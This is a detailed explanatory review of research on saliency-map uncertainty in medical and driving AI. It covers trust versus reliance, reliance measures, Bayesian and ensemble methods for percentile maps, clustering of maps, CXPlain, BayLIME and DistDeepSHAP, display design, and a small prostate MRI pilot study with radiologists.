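# Does showing the uncertainty of AI explanations help people trust them correctly in medicine and driving?

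## Saliency maps, trust and reliance

When a radiologist reads a chest X-ray with an AI model, she sees the model's finding beside the image, such as a score for how likely a lung lesion is. Many systems also overlay a heatmap that colours the parts of the X-ray that contributed most to the score. She then has to accept or overrule the finding without knowing whether the model is right in this case.

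Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, put radiologists in this position. They used 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained a lesion, and randomly assigned each radiologist to see either the model's score alone or the score with a heatmap. They expected radiologists with heatmaps to follow the model more often when it was right and overrule it more often when it was wrong. The heatmap group scored 4.7 percentage points higher on a measure that gives equal weight to finding lesions and clearing images without them. Either effect alone could produce this gain, though, and much of the disagreement about heatmaps is over whether they help people catch the model's mistakes.

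Drivers of partly automated cars face a similar choice. A display may mark the pedestrian or lane edge that led the car to brake, and the driver either leaves the car in control or takes over, usually with far less time to decide than a radiologist has.

Retraining the model or slightly altering the image can change which regions a heatmap highlights. Researchers disagree about whether seeing this variability would help doctors and drivers make better decisions.

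### What a saliency map is

Such a heatmap is called a saliency map, an image overlay that shows how much each pixel or region contributed to a model's output. Each colour represents a relevance score, which can be computed in several ways. Gradient methods measure how strongly the output responds to small changes inside the network. Grad-CAM, a common choice in radiology, does this at the network's last convolutional layer, so it produces a coarse blob rather than a sharp outline. Relevance propagation divides the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every input pixel has a share. Perturbation methods do not use the network's internals. LIME, for example, masks patches of the image, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to those changes.

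These methods define importance differently, so they can disagree about the same prediction. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) scored maps from three methods by how much they concentrated on the chest. For one of their two networks, LIME's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with those of the other two methods (0.06 to 0.45). When maps conflict, a radiologist may be tempted to pick the one that fits her own reading. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for practising radiologists, Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) warn against this because she would then be using the map to confirm what she already thought rather than to check the model.

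### Unsure answers, unstable maps and wrong maps

"Uncertainty" can refer to different problems here, one of which is that the model's answer may be uncertain. Most models attach a probability to their output. People tend to take it as a measure of reliability, but Aktas and colleagues point out that it shows only how much higher the model scores one answer than the others. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from arm and hand X-rays, in which the examination showed an abnormality but the model gave the wrong answer with 99.3% confidence.

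The map may also be unstable, whatever the model's confidence. Explanation uncertainty is how much the relevance values vary when the model, the input or the explanation method's random choices change. For example, ten retrained copies of a network might all predict a lesion with about 97% confidence, while the map marks the upper lobe of the lung in six of them and the border of the heart in the other four.

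A saliency map can also be stable and still misrepresent what the model relied on. Aktas and colleagues describe an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues progressively replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones. Several widely used saliency methods kept producing similar maps. Edges and textures in the image seem to have driven those maps. Retraining would hardly change a map of that kind, so its stability would not show that it was accurate. However, Grad-CAM passed a version of this test on both networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained.

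A wrong map lacks faithfulness, which is different from plausibility, or agreement with what a clinician expects to see. Some models that detect a collapsed lung have learned to pick up the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A faithful map of such a model marks the drain. This looks odd, and a radiologist who notices it learns that the model relies on the drain. An unfaithful map of the same model might mark the edge of the lung, where she would look herself, so she could not tell by eye that anything was wrong.

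A saliency map can look plausible even when the model's answer is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues computed the share of a map's relevance that fell within the chest and divided it by the share of the image that the chest occupies, so a value of 1 means an even spread. For their convolutional network, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three test sites, for both correct and false findings. This measure is coarse because it doesn't show whether the relevance lies on the lesion, and they ran no study with readers. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that radiologists can spot errors by checking whether the model's evidence is in a sensible place.

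### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Trust is a person's attitude towards an AI system, and reliance is whether they follow its advice. Researchers usually use Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* that researchers should measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing decisions, and that many studies have confused the two. They cite an earlier experiment in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

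Later data support this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, which leaves over 80% of the variation unexplained. Rainey and colleagues asked 94 radiographers and radiography students to rate their trust from 0 to 5 before, during and after the study. The model was right in only 12 of 21 examinations, and average trust fell by 0.7 points in both groups, but its advice still affected their decisions. Once they had seen all the AI feedback, their accuracy was 13.4 points higher than before in the examinations the model got right and 4.8 points lower in those it got wrong.

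A finding that explanations raise trust is about attitudes. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging, four of which linked explanations to higher perceived trust. This does not establish that clinicians in those four studies made better decisions.

Hospitals want appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. "More trust" is a poor goal because it tends to reduce under-reliance while increasing over-reliance. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found this pattern among 223 dermatologists. Those who trusted the system more were more likely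 to switch to its answer when they were wrong and it was right, but less likely to keep a correct answer when it disagreed. In a small survey of 33 physicians, Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, found that half trusted false AI diagnoses across the types of explanation they tested.

Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) observe in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that a general drop in trust would reduce over-reliance, but also reliance on good advice. People need reasons to doubt the bad advice in particular.

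### A worked example

Suppose an AI advises a user on a yes/no task, such as whether an X-ray shows a lesion, so that rejecting the advice means giving the other answer. The AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. The user accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. She therefore decides 80 cases correctly, 76 by accepting right answers and 4 by rejecting wrong ones. She would have scored the same by copying the AI every time, because she rejects as many right answers as wrong ones.

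Now add a display of uncertainty, and suppose it works in one of two ways.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Cases decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 76 | 16 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| Display lowers acceptance everywhere | 68 | 14 | 68 + 6 = 74 |
| Display lowers acceptance of wrong advice only | 76 | 8 | 76 + 12 = 88 |

The display that makes her warier of all advice lowers her acceptance rate by ten percentage points, from 95% to 85% for correct advice and from 80% to 70% for wrong advice. Over-reliance falls, so the display would look successful in a study that measured only over-reliance. But across 80 cases with correct advice and 20 with wrong advice, she rejects eight more correct answers and only two more wrong ones, which leaves her six cases worse off.

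If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases and acceptance falls by the same fraction *d* whether its advice is right or wrong, the share of correct decisions changes by −*d*(2*p* − 1). With *p* = 0.8, a display leaves that share unchanged only if it cuts acceptance of wrong advice by four times as many percentage points as it cuts acceptance of right advice. This standard is hard to meet, and it rises as models become more accurate.

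Blanket scepticism can also improve accuracy when most of the advice is wrong. At the hospital whose data Chapagai and colleagues used for training, only 36% of the findings that their convolutional network flagged were correct according to the hospital's labels. The labels are noisy and the true share may be higher, but on those figures, being more sceptical of every flagged finding would make people right more often, even if they hadn't learned to tell a good flag from a bad one. This calculation also gives every error equal weight, although a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan are plainly not equally harmful.

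### How researchers measure reliance

Acceptance is harder to interpret in a real experiment than in the table. A doctor who agrees with the AI may have followed it or reached the same answer alone. Most researchers therefore ask for a decision before the advice appears and another after it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this kind of design. They also caution against two popular measures, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer, because neither accounts for whether the advice was correct.

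Where answers lie on a scale, researchers often compute the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves divided by the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a dermatologist first rates a mole 40 on a scale from benign to malignant, then sees the system's rating of 80 and changes hers to 50, she has moved 10 of the 40 points between the two ratings. Her weight of advice is therefore 10/40, or 0.25. This measures how much the advice changed her rating, but not whether she should have changed it.

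Two further measures take correctness into account. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switched to the right answer after starting out wrong when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person kept the right answer when the AI was wrong. Küper and colleagues computed both for their dermatologists, who each classified 24 skin lesions with a system that the researchers had set up to be right on 19. Relative AI reliance was 10% (139 of 1,384 cases) and relative self-reliance was 86% (487 of 569).

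A person who never changes her mind would score 100% on the second figure, so a high score does not by itself show good judgement. These doctors mostly kept their first answer, although they knew the system was right about 80% of the time. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, whereas copying the system would have given them 79%. The researchers counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of these failures may have been hesitation. Under-reliance did far more damage here than over-reliance, so a display that mainly makes doctors more careful may not address the larger problem.

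Any summary score can hide this kind of imbalance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If participants accepted slightly more advice, right or wrong, the same pattern would appear whenever most of the advice was right. Studies of uncertain saliency maps also need to report results separately for right and wrong advice, but few do.

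Researchers propose three ways to handle the uncertainty of a saliency map. The first is to show it. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov et al., 2020) proposes maps that keep only the pixels marked by nearly all sampled explanations, so that a doctor can see which parts of the heatmap to rely on. The second is to reduce the uncertainty by making the map more stable, so that the doctor sees one dependable map with nothing extra to interpret. The third and most sceptical is to stop expecting even stable saliency maps to improve decisions, and to give people other grounds for doubting a model, such as a well-tested measure of its confidence.

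## How the uncertainty of a saliency map is computed

The basic way to measure a saliency map's variability is to make many maps of the same image and see how much they differ. Methods differ in what they change from one map to the next and in how they summarize the maps for a doctor or driver.

### Why one image can have many maps

One cause of variation in a saliency map is the model's weights, the numbers a network learns in training. They depend partly on the random starting point, so retrained copies of a network can be equally accurate but use different parts of the image. *But Are You Sure?* notes that explanations vary widely even among models that perform almost as well as the best one, so a model can score well on a test and still give an unrepresentative explanation.

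Another cause of uncertainty is error in measuring the input. A second X-ray of the same patient, taken a minute later, has different noise and shows the patient in a slightly different position. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) cites earlier work in which changes too small to see altered the explanation considerably while the model's prediction stayed the same. Researchers can estimate the effect of measurement error by adding noise to the image and recomputing the map many times. If they know the size of the error, they can instead calculate its effect on the map directly.

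The explanation method itself may also make random choices. LIME, the standard example, randomly picks which patches to mask. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) applied LIME to a photograph that a network had labelled "Bernese mountain dog". A time limit of 20 seconds allowed only about 100 masked copies per run, and three runs on the same photograph and network produced three noticeably different maps. The basic forms of gradient methods and relevance propagation make no random choices, so they return the same map every time for a given network and image.

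The remedy depends on which of these causes is at work. A LIME map that changes from run to run was computed from too few masked copies of the image, and using more will steady it. If the map changes when a hospital retrains the network, the training images may not determine which clue a network should use, and more computation on the explanation will not fix that.

### Sampling networks instead of training one

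The 2020 paper *How Much Can I Trust You?* deals with the weights. So does its sequel, by Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over sets of weights instead, known as the posterior:

p(W | D) = p(D | W) p(W) / ∫ p(D | W) p(W) dW

Here W is a set of weights, D is the training data, and p(W) is how plausible the weights were before training. Weights that fit the data well get a high probability. The integral covers every possible set of weights, so it is impossible to compute for a network with millions of weights. Researchers therefore sample from an approximation, and Bykov and colleagues compare three such approximations.

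Dropout takes the least computation of these methods. Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random subset of units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one unit. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but if they leave it on, each pass through the network uses a different random subset of units, and each subset counts as one sampled network. This needs no retraining, and *How Much Can I Trust You?* applies it to a standard, already trained image classifier.

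The Laplace approximation also starts from a trained network. It places a bell-shaped distribution around the learned weights and sets its width by how sharply the fit to the training data worsens as the weights change. Weights that can change a lot without harming the fit vary a lot between samples from this distribution.

An ensemble needs the most computation of the three methods. The developer trains many networks from different random starting points and treats each as a sample. Bykov and colleagues trained 100, which was feasible because their networks were small and the task was recognising handwritten digits on busy backgrounds.

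Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, tried two more methods, DropConnect and Flipout. DropConnect sets random weights to zero rather than switching off units. Flipout learns a bell-shaped distribution for the weights during training.

The choice of method affects how much the maps vary. Dropout and the Laplace approximation sample networks close to a single trained one, whereas an ensemble can contain networks that learned quite different things. With dropout, the spread also depends on the share of units that the developer switches off. In their cancer experiment, Bykov and colleagues switched off 10% of the units in the part of the network that extracts image features and 50% in the part that makes the decision. Developers usually choose these rates to improve accuracy, without considering how much the maps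 should vary.

### From a hundred maps to one percentile map

The next step is to compute one saliency map for each sampled network. Both papers mainly use relevance propagation, but any method that gives each pixel a relevance will do. A hundred networks produce a hundred maps of the same image, and so a hundred relevance values for every pixel. Those maps are samples from the distribution of explanations:

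p(R | x, D) = ∫ δ(R − R(x, W)) p(W | D) dW

R is a relevance map, x is the image, and R(x, W) is the map that the method computes for the network with weights W. The symbol δ, the Dirac measure, puts all the probability on that one map, because a fixed network and a fixed image leave nothing to chance. In words, a map is as probable as the networks that produce it. (The 2021 paper prints the formula without the δ, and read literally that version gives the average map rather than the distribution.)

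Nobody can look at a distribution over images, so the last step is to summarise it pixel by pixel. For a percentile map with M sampled networks, the value at pixel i is

map_α(i) = P_α(R₁(i), R₂(i), …, R_M(i))

where P_α sorts the M relevance values at that pixel from lowest to highest and takes the one that α per cent of them do not exceed.

At the 5th percentile, a pixel is positive only if about 95 of 100 sampled maps give it positive relevance. This produces a cautious map, which Bykov and colleagues call the Intersection. At the 95th percentile, a pixel needs positive relevance in only about 5 of the 100 maps, which produces a risky map they call the Union. The two maps score very differently on technical tests because the Intersection leaves out much of the object and the Union includes pixels outside it.

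The 2020 paper illustrates this with a photograph that a network correctly classified as a castle. Ordinary relevance propagation marked the castle but also a gas lamppost and a car. At the 5th percentile the castle stayed positive and the lamppost turned negative, and by the 95th percentile the lamppost was positive again. The lamppost therefore counted for "castle" in some sampled networks and against it in others. The 50th percentile map looked almost the same as the ordinary one. On a slide of lung tissue that a different network had correctly classified as cancer, the areas marked as cancerous hardly changed between the 5th and the 95th percentile, but the areas that counted against cancer shrank and partly switched sign.

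Computing time grows in proportion to the number of samples, and 100 samples were enough for a coarse picture in both papers. More extreme percentiles need more samples, because with 100 the 1st percentile depends on only one or two maps. Even the 5th percentile is rough. If exactly 95% of all possible networks would mark a pixel, an average of five maps in a sample of 100 will fail to mark it, but the number will often be anywhere from three to seven, so the pixel has a roughly even chance of appearing in the cautious map.

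The simplest summary is the average of the maps. Bykov and colleagues prove that, for gradient methods, integrated gradients and the basic form of relevance propagation, this average is also the map of the average prediction. For gradients, this is because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. If a hospital uses the average prediction of 100 networks, the average map therefore explains the prediction the doctor receives. Percentiles lack this advantage. A cautious map may take its value at one pixel from the 12th network and at the next pixel from the 80th, so it may not match the map of any network.

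### The nodule and the hospital marker

Computing uncertainty separately for each pixel has a drawback. Suppose a developer samples 100 networks, and all of them classify the same chest X-ray as showing a lesion. Sixty rely on a lung nodule. The other 40 rely on a marker in the corner of the image that identifies the hospital where it was taken, perhaps because more of that hospital's X-rays show lesions. In each network's saliency map, the feature it relies on has a relevance of 0.8 and everything else has a relevance of 0.

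| Summary of the 100 maps | Nodule | Hospital marker |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0 | 0 |
| Median (50th percentile) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 95th percentile | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The mean for the nodule is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the standard deviation is 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.39. The marker has the same standard deviation because swapping 0.6 and 0.4 doesn't change the result.

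The cautious map is blank, although every network relies heavily on either the nodule or the marker. The risky map marks both equally. The median map marks only the nodule, which would reassure a radiologist even though 40 of the 100 networks use the marker. She might conclude from the mean map that the model uses both and gives the nodule somewhat more weight, but no single network uses both.

These figures don't show that each network follows only one of the two clues. The table would be the same for a second set of 100 networks in which 40 use both the nodule and the marker, 20 use only the nodule, and 40 use neither and rely on some other part of the lung. In the first set, 40 networks would probably report a lesion on a healthy X-ray that carried the same marker, whereas in the second set every network that relies on the marker also relies on the nodule. A summary that treats each pixel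 separately can't distinguish the two sets because it doesn't record which places each network marks together.

Cautious maps can reveal a bad clue if nearly all the networks use it. Both Bykov papers include a network that learned to recognise horses partly by a watermark on many of the horse photographs. The watermark was still strongly marked at the 5th percentile, so at least 95% of the sampled maps highlighted it. The 5th-percentile map would not show a clue that only 40% of the networks used.

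### Sorting the maps into groups

Computing how strongly the relevance of each pair of pixels is correlated across the maps could reveal such patterns. The correlation between nodule and marker is −1 in the first set of networks and about +0.67 in the second. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than a billion pairs, so Bykov and colleagues instead cluster the maps, sorting whole maps into groups that resemble one another. They use spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). Its inventors compared the maps of many different images to find out what a network had learned about a class, whereas Bykov and colleagues apply it to many maps of a single image.

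The procedure first rescales the maps to a common range and shrinks them by replacing each block of pixels with its average. Shrinking speeds up the comparison and stops tiny shifts from making two similar maps look different. The procedure then links each map to the k maps most like it and records these links in a table M, with a 1 where two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere. Next, it computes the Laplacian L = D − M, where D is a diagonal table of how many links each map has (not the training data D above). The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups of maps with no links between them.

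In the nodule example, every map is identical to at least 39 others, so with k = 30 all of its links stay inside its own group. The links form two separate pieces, so L has two zero eigenvalues and the maps fall into groups of 60 and 40. Averaging within each group gives one map that highlights only the nodule and another that highlights only the marker, both at 0.8. Bykov and colleagues treat each group's share of the maps, here 60% and 40%, as the strength of that strategy. A radiologist who saw the two maps with these percentages would know that something was wrong with the model.

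With real maps, some links run between groups, so the eigenvalues come close to zero without reaching it, and the analyst looks for a sudden jump in their size to decide how many groups there are. For one image of a pair of trousers, Bykov and colleagues found seven clusters among the maps of a small network sampled with dropout. It is unclear whether a doctor could use seven maps. Shrinking the maps is risky in radiology because averaging over large blocks can dilute a small nodule until it no longer affects the grouping. The method also can only group the maps that the sampling has produced. If a developer uses the Laplace approximation around a network that relies on the nodule, the sampling may never produce the 40 networks that rely on the marker.

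### Methods that vary something else

Schwab and Karlen train a second model, CXPlain, to explain the diagnostic model, which they leave unchanged. They first measure how much the diagnostic model's error grows when they remove one feature from the input. In an image, a feature is a block of neighbouring pixels, because removing a single pixel rarely changes anything. Suppose the error on an X-ray is 0.3 and rises to 0.9 when they blank out the block with the nodule. That block's contribution is 0.6. If the other blocks' contributions add up to 0.2, its share is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. CXPlain learns to predict these shares from the image alone, so it can explain a new X-ray before anyone knows the right diagnosis.

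Schwab and Karlen use the bootstrap to estimate how uncertain the shares are. They draw a new training set of the same size from the original one, with some images appearing several times and others not at all, and train an explanation model on it. They repeat this many times. The median of the models' outputs is the importance of a block, and the distance between a low and a high percentile is its uncertainty. This spread reflects how well the explanation models could learn from the available images. It does not measure how the diagnostic model itself might have turned out differently. In the nodule example, CXPlain would therefore explain whichever network the hospital had installed, without indicating that the other kind existed.

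BayLIME replaces the simple model that LIME fits to the masked images with a Bayesian one. The user supplies a prior estimate of how important each patch is, taken for instance from the maps of similar images or from another explanation method. For a single patch, the combined estimate is

(λ × prior estimate + n × estimate from the masked images) / (λ + n)

where λ is the number of observations that the prior estimate is worth and n is the effective number of masked images, after giving less weight to those that differ more from the original. The uncertainty follows from the same numbers, since the standard deviation is 1/√(λ + n). If the prior estimate is 0.2 with λ = 50, and the masked images suggest 0.6 with n = 150, the combined estimate is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

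Zhao and colleagues designed this mainly to make LIME's maps steadier, and it does so because the prior estimate stays the same from run to run. In the example, raising λ to 850 gives an estimate of 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard deviation has shrunk by more than half with no new observations, because the user gave the prior more weight. If the prior estimate is wrong, the map will be wrong too, but the small standard deviation will make it look precise.

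DistDeepSHAP varies the reference, the input that represents the absence of information. It builds on DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. A pixel's Shapley value is its share of the difference between the model's output for the actual image and its output for the reference. It equals the pixel's average contribution when the pixels are added in every possible order. These values depend on the reference. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compares using a single black image as the reference with using 1,000 random training images. Dark pixels received little credit with the black reference, since they hardly differ from it, but a large share with the training images. On a chest X-ray, the air around a collapsed lung is dark, so a black reference could give little credit to the region that matters for the diagnosis.

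Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Shapley Explanation for Features Importance Estimation Under Uncertainty*, expressed this dependence as intervals by treating the reference as variable. *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows that the usual Shapley value is an average of the values for single references, so one can compute each of those separately and use their spread to put a confidence interval around the average. The width of this interval shows how precisely the average is estimated, not how sensitive the explanation is to the choice of reference. If a pixel's values have a standard deviation of 0.3 across 100 references, the 95% interval for the average is about ±0.06. With 10,000 references it narrows to about ±0.006, although the values for different references differ as much as before.

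*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) presents a newer approach based on conformal inference, which sets the width of an interval from the errors on held-out cases. This guarantees that the interval covers the true value at a chosen rate, even with limited data. Earlier work had done this for individual features, but the guarantee held only on average over all cases. For example, if a tenth of patients have a rare condition and the rest have a common one, intervals can be right for 90% of patients overall but for 96% of those with the common condition and only 36% of those with the rare one. The 2026 method ties its guarantee to the characteristics of each case. It works at the level of whole types of data, such as a scan or a patient's records, so a doctor could use it to see how much a prediction depended on the scan, but not which part of the scan.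 Its experiments found clinically meaningful differences between cases in how much each type of data contributed.

### Putting the result on a screen

The most direct way for a developer to show users how the samples vary is to add a second map. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro place a map of the standard deviation next to the mean map. A pixel that is bright in the mean map and dark in the standard deviation map is one that the sampled networks consistently relied on. The viewer has to compare the two images point by point, which a radiologist might have time to do but a driver would not.

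A slider over the percentiles lets the viewer move from the cautious map to the risky one. The papers print this as a row of five maps, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. In the nodule example, the map would be blank until about the 40th percentile, where the nodule would appear, and the marker would appear at about the 60th. An attentive user could work out that 60 networks mark the nodule and 40 mark the marker, but not that these are two separate groups of networks.

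Error bars suit explanations with few parts. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro use them for a model that predicts house prices from eight features, with a bar for each feature's importance and a line for its standard deviation. A saliency map has too many pixels for this, but BayLIME's patches or CXPlain's blocks could each have an error bar. So could regions a radiologist would name, such as the upper lobe or the border of the heart.

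Another option is to combine everything into one map. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro divide the standard deviation by the mean, so a high value signals an unreliable pixel. The ratio becomes erratic where the mean is close to zero, including at pixels that count strongly for the prediction in half the networks and strongly against it in the other half. Bykov and colleagues instead colour each pixel by how many of the sampled maps give it noticeable relevance, from dark blue for almost none to red for nearly all. For their slides of lung cancer, they also drew the differences between maps, with grey for areas that the ordinary map includes but the cautious one drops, and green for areas that only the risky map adds.

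The choice of colour scale can hide much of this uncertainty. In the 2020 paper, the researchers rescaled each percentile map so that its own highest relevance appears as full red. A cautious map whose strongest pixel has a relevance of 0.02 then looks as vivid as a risky map whose strongest pixel has a relevance of 0.8. For the lung slide, they also took the square root of every relevance, a common step in medical work because it makes faint areas easier to see. On a scale from 0 to 1, this raises a relevance of 0.04 to 0.2, so weak evidence appears five times as strong. Scaling all the maps by one shared maximum, as Bykov and colleagues later did for their combined map, at least keeps brightness comparable across percentiles.

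## The case for showing users the uncertainty

Researchers who want to show doctors the uncertainty of a saliency map usually argue that a single map doesn't show that other, equally accurate networks would have marked other regions. They add that doctors weigh uncertain evidence every day, so they could use a display of this variability to see where to look again. Only one published experiment, a small 2022 pilot on prostate scans, appears to have tried such displays with radiologists.

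### From one map to a second look

A doctor who sees a single saliency map can't tell which parts of it would change if the model were retrained. *How Much Can I Trust You?* warns that "blind belief in explanations" can produce more trust than the explanations deserve. Ordinary saliency maps do seem to have this effect. In the 68 user studies reviewed in *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), they led people to assume that the AI was right and to agree with it, even when its prediction was wrong or uncertain. This doesn't show that marking the uncertain parts of a map would prevent the problem.

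A hospital that uses a single fixed network could object that the retrained copies are irrelevant, since none of them read this patient's X-ray. One answer is that their disagreement shows how weakly the training images support the installed network's way of reading X-rays. If 40 of 100 retrained copies rely on a hospital marker, as in the nodule example, the hospital has good reason to check whether its own network does too. But its engineers could check this before installing the network, without involving a radiologist who is reading a patient's scan.

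The claim that doctors can handle uncertain evidence has some support. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed intensive care and emergency doctors, who did not expect any model to be perfect and found a model more trustworthy when its limits were disclosed. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) gave 28 healthcare professionals an AI system for breast cancer decisions that reported its confidence. When the confidence was low, the participants agreed with the system less and took longer. When it was high, however, they trusted the system more, relied on it too much and became less accurate. The scores described confidence in the prediction rather than in the explanation map, but a map that marks some regions as certain might reassure people in the same way.

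Bykov and colleagues describe how a pathologist might use the variability. She could start with the regions on the cautious map to find the most important cancerous areas sooner. She could also use her own expertise to judge the areas of low confidence. For screening, where missing a tiny tumour is worse than checking some healthy tissue, they recommend the risky map. They expect the two maps together to speed up diagnosis and reduce oversights, but they did not test them with pathologists.

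A case from a related method shows how displaying uncertainty could prompt a doctor to ask the patient a useful question. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the uncertainty of a prediction by the features that cause it. The model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The method put the total uncertainty at 0.916 and attributed 0.48 of it, just over half, to the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist commented that yes or no was not enough and that doctors would need to know how much he smoked.

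A display of uncertain regions helps in this way only if the network's errors tend to be in those regions. Suppose a network has misread ten of the 100 regions on a slide, and the pathologist has time to recheck 20. If she picks them at random, she will recheck two of the misread regions on average. If she rechecks the 20 most uncertain regions instead, and six of the misread regions are among them, she will recheck all six. But if uncertainty is unrelated to error, she will again recheck about two, and she may have skipped regions that looked odd to her.

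The variability also concerns which tissue the networks relied on, and a pathologist who looks at that tissue again can find out whether it is cancerous, but not why the networks differ. Her second look helps if networks tend to differ on tissue that is hard to read, or if some of them rely on something she can recognise as irrelevant, such as the hospital marker.

### What ten clinicians asked for

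Tonekaboni and her co-authors interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were still in training. In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the intensive care clinicians considered an imaginary alarm that warned of an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient whose doctor had not suspected one. The emergency clinicians considered an imaginary system that ranked a patient who seemed generally well as high risk.

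The clinicians wanted to know which variables had driven the prediction, and they regarded a certainty score for the prediction as a kind of explanation that would complement the result. The interviewers' list of questions asked whether knowing the model's confidence in a specific case would change the clinician's reaction, but it didn't cover whether the explanation itself was stable. Researchers who cite these interviews to support showing uncertainty in saliency maps are therefore applying them to something the clinicians did not discuss.

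The clinicians also suggested using the score as a threshold, so that the system would report a result only when it was very certain. Many of them complained of "alarm or click fatigue" from their existing systems. A threshold would withhold uncertain results, and the nearest equivalent for a saliency map would be to show only the stable regions. One of Tonekaboni and colleagues' proposed criteria also counts against disclosure. They want explanations to change with clinically relevant differences between patients but stay the same when developers change the model's design, because inconsistent explanations damage clinicians' trust.

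Ten people from one hospital, most of whom already knew something about machine learning, can't represent clinicians in general. None of them read scans for the study, and radiologists may want something different from doctors who have minutes to respond to an alarm.

### The prostate pilot

Trombley, Gulum and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Uncertainty-Based Deep Learning Explanations for Prostate Lesion Detection*, tested the idea on ten board-certified radiologists with no experience of machine learning. The radiologists judged whether prostate MRI scans showed a lesion. The researchers had trained a neural network for the same task on a public set of scans covering 330 lesions in 204 patients. On scans not used in training, the network detected 85% of those with a lesion and correctly cleared 88% of those without one.

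Each radiologist first heard a scripted introduction to the methods and practised on scans shown with their maps and the true outlines of the lesions. She then read 24 scans with a map, four for each of six methods. Four of the methods showed uncertainty: CXPlain, DistDeepSHAP, BayLIME, and the percentile maps from *How Much Can I Trust You?*, known as BLRP. For BLRP, the radiologists saw five maps, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The other two methods, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, gave ordinary maps without uncertainty. Integrated gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel as a blank reference image gradually turns into the actual scan. Finally, each radiologist read five other scans without a map and marked the region that mattered most to her decision. The ten radiologists read 29 scans each, which gave 290 responses.

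Trombley and colleagues scored the answers with the F1 score, which combines missed lesions and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of lesions the radiologists found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed lesions. A perfect reader scores 100%. The numbers of responses in the table follow from the design.

| What the radiologist saw | Responses | F1 score | 95% interval |
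|---|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 50 | 58.82 | 46.24 to 64.30 |
| Scan and map | 80 | 63.86 | 53.45 to 68.41 |
| Scan, map and uncertainty | 160 | 66.81 | 62.22 to 74.36 |

The radiologists improved by 5 points with the map and by another 3 with the uncertainty added. Sensitivity, the share of lesions found, hardly rose. Without maps, the radiologists tended to raise false alarms, and most of the improvement seems to have come from raising fewer of them.

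The abstract gives a larger improvement of "up to 20%" for BayLIME, the best of the six methods. This could mean 20 points or a fifth of the original score. The researchers call the 8-point gain "8%" elsewhere, so they may mean points. In that case, BayLIME would have scored about 79, and the other three methods with uncertainty would have averaged about 63, slightly less than the two ordinary methods. The whole advantage of the uncertainty displays would then have come from BayLIME. If they mean a fifth, BayLIME scored about 71 and the other three averaged about 66.

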